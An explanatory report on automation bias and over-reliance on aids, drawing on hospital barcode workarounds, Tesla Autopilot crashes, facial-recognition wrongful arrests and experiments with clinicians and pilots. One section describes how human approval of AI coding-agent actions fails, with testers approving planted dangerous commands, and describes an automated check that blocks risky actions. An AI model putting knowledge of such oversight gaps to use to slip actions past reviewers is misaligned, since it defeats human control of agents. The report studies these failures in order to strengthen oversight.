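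Workload is a strong predictor of workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports on 5,793 doses given by 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. Observers who accompanied the nurses saw at least one workaround in 62.7 percent of the doses. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. If half the doses on a better-staffed ward involved a workaround, about 85 percent would on a worse-staffed one. The odds were also 3.6 times as high in the evening as in the early morning. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, so more training would probably not have solved the problem.

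An earlier analysis of the Dutch data, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), found that errors were more common when nurses used workarounds. This doesn't show how many errors the workarounds caused, because a rushed nurse is more likely both to skip a scan and to pick up the wrong drug.

### When a workaround is a repair

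Some workarounds protect patients when a rule doesn't suit the situation. For *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and colleagues followed nurses through 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals. Hospital policy required nurses to take a computer cart to the bedside so they could check the patient's electronic record as they gave each drug. When a patient was in isolation with an antibiotic-resistant infection, many nurses left the cart at the door so it would not carry bacteria to the next patient.

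The nurses knew that this made a medication mistake more likely, so they invented other checks. Some printed the record, used it in the room and threw it away there. Sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read the record aloud while the nurse prepared the drug. A manager who banned the practice and changed nothing else would lower the risk of medication errors but raise the risk of spreading infection, probably without knowing it.

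The study did not count errors, so it can't show that the substitute checks worked as well as the official one. A manager can still judge a workaround by asking what the rule was meant to prevent and whether anything still prevents it. The colleague at the door still compares the drug with the prescription. But if a nurse scans a copied barcode on a doorframe, the patient's identity is unconfirmed unless the nurse checks it some other way.

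Bans also make workarounds harder to find. Nurses told Debono and colleagues about their practices in hushed voices and called themselves "naughty". Some believed that managers quietly expected them to break the rules but would not defend them if a patient came to harm. Nurses on one ward known for following policy strictly often worked through their breaks and stayed late, according to fellow staff. Koppel, interviewed by Palmer in *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, advises treating existing workarounds as clues to what needs fixing.

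### Driver assistance and the missing driver

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. On an easy road the car may need no help for an hour, so looking away makes little difference until the car meets something it can't handle.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them, killing 14 people. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of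 the 109, and for more than ten in 19. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers about 130 metres in five seconds. But in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

Tesla's Autopilot already warned inattentive drivers. After a fatal crash in 2016, NHTSA noted that drivers who ignored the warnings could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive, and it closed its inquiry without identifying a pattern of defects. The drivers in the later crashes had met Tesla's criteria for attention, so a driver could evidently satisfy the system without watching the road. The number of reminders drivers obey is therefore a poor measure of how closely they are supervising.

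The design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. When a driver turned the wheel slightly to adjust the car's position, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused the steering and resumed it afterwards. In another 111 crashes, drivers appear to have switched off the steering without realising it while the cruise control kept the car moving. This mode error left drivers little time to recover. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", since other manufacturers use words such as "assist".

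NHTSA's figures can't show whether cars using Autopilot crash more or less often than cars driven without it. Tesla mostly learns of crashes severe enough to fire an airbag or tighten a seat belt, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes that police report. The data also leave out drivers who took over in time. There is much stronger evidence that Tesla could not count on every driver to supervise Autopilot as attentively as its design required.

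Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger controls. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, describing a "critical safety gap" that had led to "foreseeable misuse", a phrase that also matters in product law. Quartz reported that NHTSA immediately opened another investigation because cars with the update had also crashed and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns.

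### Facial recognition matches that became arrests

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns photographs of people who look similar. Police departments commonly tell officers to treat these results as leads and to investigate them before arresting anyone.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments that used facial recognition software. Fifteen had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. The newspaper identified 75 departments that used the software, but most provided no records or too little detail to judge, so the share among all departments could be quite different.

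A detective near St. Louis was looking for two men who had beaten a security guard. He used a blurred picture of a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask to search a database of more than 250,000 mug shots. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, and city policy warned officers that results were "nonscientific" and not a sufficient basis for any decision. The search results included Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four.

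Detectives then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, but chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him to think about the attacker's complexion and hat. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge eventually threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

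A large database makes this kind of mistake likely even with good software. Suppose the software gives a high score to only one innocent person in 100,000. A search of 250,000 photographs will return 2.5 innocent people on average. If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software always finds him when he is, the search will also return an average of 0.5 culprits, so each name on the list has about a one-in-six chance of being right. The score does not help much, because it measures how alike two pictures are, not how likely they are to show the same person. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after a "93 percent match", although he lived some 300 miles from the crime.

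People can also pass on a lead without saying that software produced it. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail although she had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator sent a picture of a Maryland fraud suspect to an email list, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the software had identified her, but he told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

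Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against police use of the technology. They count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests. Their list includes Angela Lipps, another grandmother, who spent about six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). It leaves out Jason Vernau, whose case the Post describes. More accurate software would not have helped him, because the software correctly identified him in a bank's video. He was there to cash a legitimate cheque, and police never compared the times.

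Police rarely disclose when they have used the software, so nobody can compare these cases with the number of correct arrests. The software can work well as a source of leads. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined matches with phone locations and social media posts, and prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions.

Telling officers to find "something more" than a facial recognition match has not been enough. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* quotes an Orlando police policy that treats a match as only a lead and requires officers to make their own identification. Orlando police put Beau Burgess's decades-old mug shot in a photo lineup and arrested him after a hotel employee picked him. Prosecutors later declined to pursue the case. The software had chosen Burgess because he looked like the suspect, and a witness was likely to choose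 him for the same reason, so the lineup did less to confirm the match than it seemed to. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a 2024 settlement barred officers from asking for an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup. Facial recognition searches have since fallen 91 percent from their 2023 level, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether officers gave up useless searches or useful ones, so Detroit would also need to track how many crimes it solves.

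In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky applied a similar rule in allowing Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who had him arrested over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The detective works in Florence, where the Post had already found four arrests without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor told the newspaper that he trusted officers to use common sense.

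### Why people ignore alerts

Disuse is often a reasonable response to an aid that is usually wrong, even if it looks like carelessness from outside. At the four hospitals whose records Koppel and colleagues analysed, about 2,000 alerts a month led a nurse to change the drug or the patient. In a single month, nurses overrode 33,148 alerts about drugs. The two counts come from different years, but together they suggest at least 16 overridden alerts for every useful one, so a nurse who assumed that the next alert was a scanning problem would usually have been right.

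Software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has to detect even rarer problems. Only about one in 50 of its alerts may be correct, as with the alarm for a one-in-1,000 condition described earlier. If checking an alert takes two minutes, a doctor will spend more than an hour and a half on alerts for each dangerous prescription found. That time is well spent if the prescription would have killed someone, but not if it would have caused a mild stomach ache.

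More generally, an alert is worth checking when

*p* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is correct, *H* is the harm that checking a correct alert would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking, in the same units as *H*. When the danger is rare, *p* depends mainly on false alarms. In the example, catching every dangerous prescription instead of 99 percent of them would leave *p* at about 2 percent. Halving the false alarms would nearly double it. A designer who wants doctors to read the alerts should therefore start by removing the false ones, even at the cost of missing a few minor problems.

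Overriding alerts becomes dangerous when serious and trivial ones look or sound the same. The barcode scanners that Koppel and colleagues studied beeped for most functions, and nurses could confuse the beep for a wrong scan with the beep for a good one. A nurse who had learned to ignore beeps about torn labels might then ignore one about the wrong patient. The hospital could replace the torn labels and give the wrong-patient alert its own sound, since telling nurses to take every alert seriously would not help for long.

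### Predicting the changes before release

An assessor can start by watching people do the work before the new system arrives. Debono and colleagues mapped the official process from policies and training sessions, then shadowed nurses and asked about each departure from it. They covered morning, evening and night shifts on every day of the week. The Dutch results suggest giving extra time to evenings and the worst-staffed wards, because an assessor who visits only on quiet mornings will miss much of what happens.

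The assessor should next ask how much extra work each rule creates for the person who has to follow it. If scanning adds 20 seconds to each dose, and a nurse gives five drugs to each of eight patients, the round will take over 13 minutes longer. If the schedule doesn't allow for that time, the nurse will have to make it up elsewhere, and the assessor should find out where.

The assessor can then list the tempting shortcuts by asking users how a busy colleague would get the job done faster. People often answer this more freely than a question about themselves. If replacing a torn wristband takes four minutes and scanning a copy takes two seconds, staff will probably make copies. The hospital could remove most of the temptation by putting a wristband printer on each ward before the system is released. Users may also suggest fixes. In the focus groups described in *Facilitators and barriers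 in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists proposed several for the barriers they met, and they did not want to go back to working without barcodes.

During a trial, the assessor watches the same work again and compares it with what they saw on the first visit. They add any new practice to the list, along with the reason for it and what it puts at risk.

### Logs that show a change in use

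Observation is too expensive to continue forever, so after release the assessor has to rely mainly on records. It helps to decide which patterns will prompt action before looking at the records, because a team that sees the numbers first can usually find an innocent explanation for them. The thresholds here are reasonable starting points, to be adjusted to a team's own risks.

| Log | Pattern that should prompt action | First response |
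|---|---|---|
| Overrides, with the reason, place and time | One reason accounts for a third of them, or one ward's rate is twice the average | Fix the equipment or rule behind them |
| Acceptance rate | Users accept a larger share of the aid's outputs than is really correct | Re-examine a random sample of accepted outputs |
| Time spent on each decision | The typical time is too short to read the output | Watch some users, then reduce the number of decisions |
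| Use outside the intended conditions | It happens once where an error could kill, or grows for three months in a row | Block that use, or test the system in those conditions |
| Steps that look faked | A nurse scans patients in two different rooms within five seconds | Look for copied barcodes and find out why nurses need them |

An acceptance rate means little unless it is compared with the aid's accuracy. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and users accept 99 percent of its outputs, they accept at least four wrong outputs out of every 100 the aid produces. A very low acceptance rate may mean that the aid is not worth having.

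A log of overrides is more useful if it records the reason for each one. Automated dispensing cabinets let a nurse override the system and take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order, which is sensible in an emergency but can become a habit. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes a proposal to make nurses select a reason for each override so that administrators can find and fix the technical faults that lead to overrides. The list of reasons should be short and include "no time", or people will choose whichever reason comes first.

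Logs become less reliable when managers use them to judge individuals. Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025), in *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, describe a project that set each nurse a target of scanning at least 95 percent of wristbands and drug labels. A clear target makes problems easy to see. But burn patients' wristbands may be especially hard to scan, and a nurse can reach 95 percent by scanning a copy on a doorframe instead.

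Similarly, at one of the Australian hospitals, the software put a warning about overdue drugs beside the patient's name, where colleagues could see which nurse was late. Nurses there felt it marked them as lazy or unable to cope. At the other hospital, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses generally saw it as a useful reminder. Nurses at that hospital also shared patients as a team, which may explain part of the difference. Some nurses in the study cleared the warning by marking the drug as "delayed", which made the record look better while the patient was still waiting for the drug.

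### How people approve an AI agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents have changed their habits in similar ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

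*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, summarises a study of millions of interactions with the company's agents. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

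People may be growing careless as the agent keeps succeeding, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. Or they may have learned which moments need attention. A programmer who stops approving routine commands one by one, and instead steps in when the work goes wrong, may be supervising better than before.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users review commands carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, so a rate of 97 percent is not suspicious in itself. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to read and disagree about the direction of the work.

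Anthropic got better evidence by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Even so, selective supervision does not explain why people would approve an obviously dangerous command, and these results favour the first reading for requests that arrive one after another.

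The evidence for the second reading is weaker than it looks. Users who approve each action can refuse it when asked, but users who have turned off approval requests can only interrupt, so changing the setting would by itself increase interruptions somewhat. The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often, despite the freedom they give the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study as reprinted in The Greek Courier, notes that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. None of these figures shows whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant faults in work that people supervise selectively and count how many they catch.

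Manual approval of every action caught so little that moving away from it still seems sensible. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team users. The check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, and it stopped 89 percent of the planted commands. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and benefits when its agents can work longer without a person, so a team should try the check on its own projects before relying on it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A team could keep manual approval for the few commands it cannot undo, and log how long people take over each one. If the log shows that someone approved deleting a database in under a second, the team needs to change how it asks for approval.

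## Measuring over-reliance on automated advice

Anthropic's test with planted commands used the basic method for measuring over-reliance, which is to give people advice the tester knows is wrong and count how often they follow it. The tester also needs a control group that does the same task without the advice, because people make mistakes on their own too. Many assessors have neither advice they know is wrong nor a control group, so they measure only how often people agree with the aid.

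### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose an aid reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 of them right. Two radiologists each agree with it 900 times.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 900 of 900 | 800 of 900 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Agreement with the aid | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 200 |

Suppose two readers review the same cases with an aid that makes 100 errors. Reader A catches every error and otherwise accepts the aid's advice. Reader B catches none and also overrules the aid 100 times when it is right, so B would do better by accepting everything. Both readers agree with the aid at the same rate, which equals the aid's accuracy and might reassure a manager.

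Agreement doesn't even show that people looked at the advice. If the aid and a radiologist are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 82 percent of the time when the radiologist never sees the aid's answer. (Both are right in 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 1 percent.)

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize research on clinical AI more broadly. They call it a "trap" to judge these systems mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, because such evaluations often fail to show when the AI is useful to clinicians.

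### A test with planted errors

For the warfarin aid, an assessor could take 200 past cases for which experts have agreed on the right decision. In 180 of them the aid gives good advice. In ten the assessor deletes a warning that the aid should have given, and in another ten replaces the recommended dose with a wrong one. Half the pharmacists work through the cases with the aid and half without. The results might look like this:

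| Cases | Wrong decisions with the aid | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a missing warning | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 with a wrong dose | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 180 with good advice | 4 percent | 15 percent |

The first row shows omission errors. Pharmacists with the aid missed 50 percent of the problems and those without it missed 20 percent, so the aid accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage points. The second row shows commission errors, and the aid again adds 30 points. The 4 percent in the third row are cases in which a pharmacist rejected good advice, which is a form of disuse. Over the whole test, the aid causes about six errors per pharmacist and prevents about 20.

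The assessor has to decide how many errors to plant. If the real aid fails once in 1,000 cases and the test version fails once in ten, the pharmacists will soon become suspicious and check more than usual. Planting only a few errors avoids this but gives an imprecise answer. Even with 100 planted errors, a measured rate near 50 percent could be off by about ten points, and by more if the same five pharmacists made all 100 decisions. So a realistic test needs many pharmacists, each given only one or two errors. It should also use past cases, or have a colleague ready to step in before a wrong dose reaches a patient.

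### The first experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 volunteers a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, the volunteers steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, through four half-hour sessions for some volunteers, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

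The volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 percent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When other volunteers had nothing to do except monitor, they caught about 97 percent, whether reliability was constant or variable. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work and no reason to change how they divided their attention.

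People can over-rely on automation by missing what it leaves out or by acting on false information it gives them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported an example of the second in 1998. During a simulated flight, airline pilots received a warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot shut the engine down. When they described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" supporting signs that had not been there, so asking people whether they checked does not let an assessor establish that they did.

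The engine result is an imperfect measure of over-reliance. A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, but an airliner can fly on one engine, so acting on a doubtful warning may be prudent. The study also had no comparison group of pilots without the warning system.

An experiment that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999 did have an unaided group. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

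| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent without it. They also followed, on average, 65 percent of the six wrong instructions. Twenty-three percent of the students followed all six, and only one student followed none.

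Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it was right on 88 of the 100 events. It raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by just over 50 when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving their overall accuracy only if it had been wrong on about 20 of the 100 events instead of 12. People would probably be more careful with a real aid that failed that often, so the true limit may be higher.

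In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues tested specialists who examine mammograms, using films with an unusually large share of cancers that detection software had failed to mark. Specialists who saw the films with the software's marks detected 21 percent of the unmarked cancers, while a separate group who saw them without the software detected 46 percent. These figures show how a system can lower people's performance on the cases it misses, where their judgment matters most. They don't show that the software did more harm than good, because it could also have helped specialists detect the cancers it did mark.

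In a later paper from the same project, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues explain why this had been easy to miss. Earlier studies had found that, on average, the software helped or made no difference. But it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others, and an average near zero can hide both effects. An assessor should therefore look separately at the cases the aid gets wrong, and at the strongest and weakest users.

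### Current medical AI

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

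| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderate | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

These drops are very large, but they are differences between scores with correct advice and scores with wrong advice. A radiologist working alone might have scored somewhere between the two columns, so part of each drop may come from losing good advice. The suggestions also did not come from a real AI, and the researchers chose the 30 percent error rate.

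*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested over-reliance on AI advice in pathology. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

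Counting reversals works less well for numerical estimates, because people often move only part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. An expert who first estimates 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means that the expert adopted it completely. The formula fails when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

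In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists almost as much as their own first judgement. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, a tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. But averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually a good idea, so a weight near 0.5 on the AI's estimate doesn't prove over-reliance. Giving wrong advice as much weight as correct advice would be better evidence.

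### The ChatGPT trial and its critics

Language models add a further concern because they can present a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose with plausible reasons. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references.

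Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

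Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The problem persisted after training, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it because all the physicians had taken the course. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 trained physicians.

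Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, with the stated aim of measuring automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows only that bad advice is harmful, which was not in doubt, and not that people trust machines too much. They argue that wrong information makes diagnoses worse whatever its source, and that a textbook or a senior colleague might have misled the physicians just as much.

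Five randomly assigned groups would settle the matter:

| Group | Advice | Source the physicians are told |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Correct | ChatGPT |
| 3 | Correct | A senior physician |
| 4 | Flawed | ChatGPT |
| 5 | Flawed | A senior physician |

The text of the advice would have to be identical in groups 2 and 3, and in groups 4 and 5. Suppose flawed advice lowers scores by 14 points when physicians think it comes from ChatGPT. If it also lowers scores by 14 points when they think it comes from a colleague, the critics are right. If the second drop is only 5 points, the other 9 come from the belief that a machine produced the advice. Group 1 would show whether physicians with a sometimes faulty aid do worse than physicians with none. Qazi and colleagues had only groups like 2 and 4.

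Rodman and Zwaan have since argued for this last comparison more generally in a 2026 article. According to *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, which summarises the article, biases in a language model do not automatically make it defective, and researchers should ask whether people reason better with the model than alone.

The objection is a sound criticism of the trial's title. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy an aid, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague would have been equally persuasive. It does matter when the hospital chooses a remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of AI will not help much if physicians would have believed the same paragraph from anyone.

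Some experiments already include one of the missing groups. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked volunteers to classify tissue samples with or without advice from a biased AI. On the ten samples where the bias mattered, volunteers with the AI made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The AI's wrong advice was worse than no advice, although the volunteers who received it still classified most of the ten samples correctly. The experiment did not test whether the source of the advice mattered.

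### Physicians and a useless classifier

In the ChatGPT trial, the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were correct. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice a bad system if they saw the results. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless.

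| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Recovery without it | 20 percent | 70 percent |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89 percent | 78 percent |
| Treated, "lowly sensitive" | 56 percent | 37 percent |
| Correct effectiveness rating, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Rating given, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
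| Rating given, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. Their stated attitudes to AI did not predict how much they followed the labels. In the second experiment, the physicians rated a worthless drug as moderately effective and still believed it worked better for one group.

The physicians could not easily learn the truth from the patients they saw. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and recovery rates in two groups of that size often differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. But chance differences would be in favour of the "lowly sensitive" patients as often as the others, so they can't explain why the average rating leaned so strongly one way. In the second experiment, the physicians also limited their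 own evidence by leaving only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system was experimental or validated. In practice, they would have had a medical history and their own training to weigh against the labels. Their lack of information excuses the early decisions better than the final ratings, which came after 60 results.

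The experiment is also relevant to the dispute over the ChatGPT trial. The same team had earlier run the task with ordinary internet users, without explicitly telling them that the labels came from an AI, and found the same pattern. This suggests that a label from any apparently official source may be enough to produce the pattern, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect. However, the two groups of participants were too different for a proper comparison.

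### Why people follow wrong advice

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) groups the causes of over-reliance into three kinds, building on a proposal by Mosier and Skitka. People save effort by using the aid's answer instead of working out their own. They trust the aid as an expert. They also feel less responsible for the result because the aid seems to share the work, much as members of a group may each do less than they would alone.

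The best evidence for the first cause comes from experiments that vary when people see the advice. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment the students saw a computer's answer before giving their own. They made errors 27 percent of the time when the computer was wrong and 13 percent when it was right, whether its overall accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 percent. The researchers treat the first figure as misuse and the second as disuse. But without an unaided group, they can't tell how many of the errors counted as misuse the students would have made anyway.

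In related experiments, the students gave their own answers before they saw the computer's. At the end, they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers in ten randomly chosen trials, using either their own answers or the computer's. Even among students who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own. Showing the advice later apparently turned over-reliance into disuse, though the first measure was whether students followed a hint on one photograph and the second was whether they bet on their whole record.

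Trust doesn't fully explain over-reliance. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was right about 94 percent of the time, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Alberdi and colleagues found harmful effects of mammography software even among readers who said they mistrusted it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. However, other experiments have found that stated trust predicts how often people use a tool.

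The evidence on how responsibility affects over-reliance is mixed. People may relax because an aid shares the work, and adding a second person could lessen or worsen this effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

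Parasuraman and Manzey developed a further explanation, based on attention, in a 2010 review. People with other tasks shift their attention away from whatever seems to be under control. Some people even look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in, like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator who stared at a display from which the glideslope pointer had vanished.

Alberdi and colleagues add causes that don't involve excessive trust. Software that marks many harmless spots takes up readers' time, because radiologists feel they must explain each mark, and a tired or hurried reader may then miss a cancer elsewhere. Readers may also become less cautious about borderline cases. A reader who would call a woman back for a moderately suspicious shadow when working alone may wait to see whether the software marks it, and not call her back if it doesn't. The two causes need different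 corrections, and telling readers to be less complacent would address neither.

### What makes the effect stronger

Workload has its clearest effect on monitoring. The volunteers in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments missed few failures until they also had to steer and manage fuel. Time pressure has less consistent effects on how people use advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, time pressure did not make pathologists reverse correct judgements more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. Other experiments have found that people rely less on automation when they are short of time.

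Users also caught fewer failures when the system's reliability was steady (33 percent) than when it varied (82 percent). This is a problem for designers, who would not make a system erratic just to keep its users alert.

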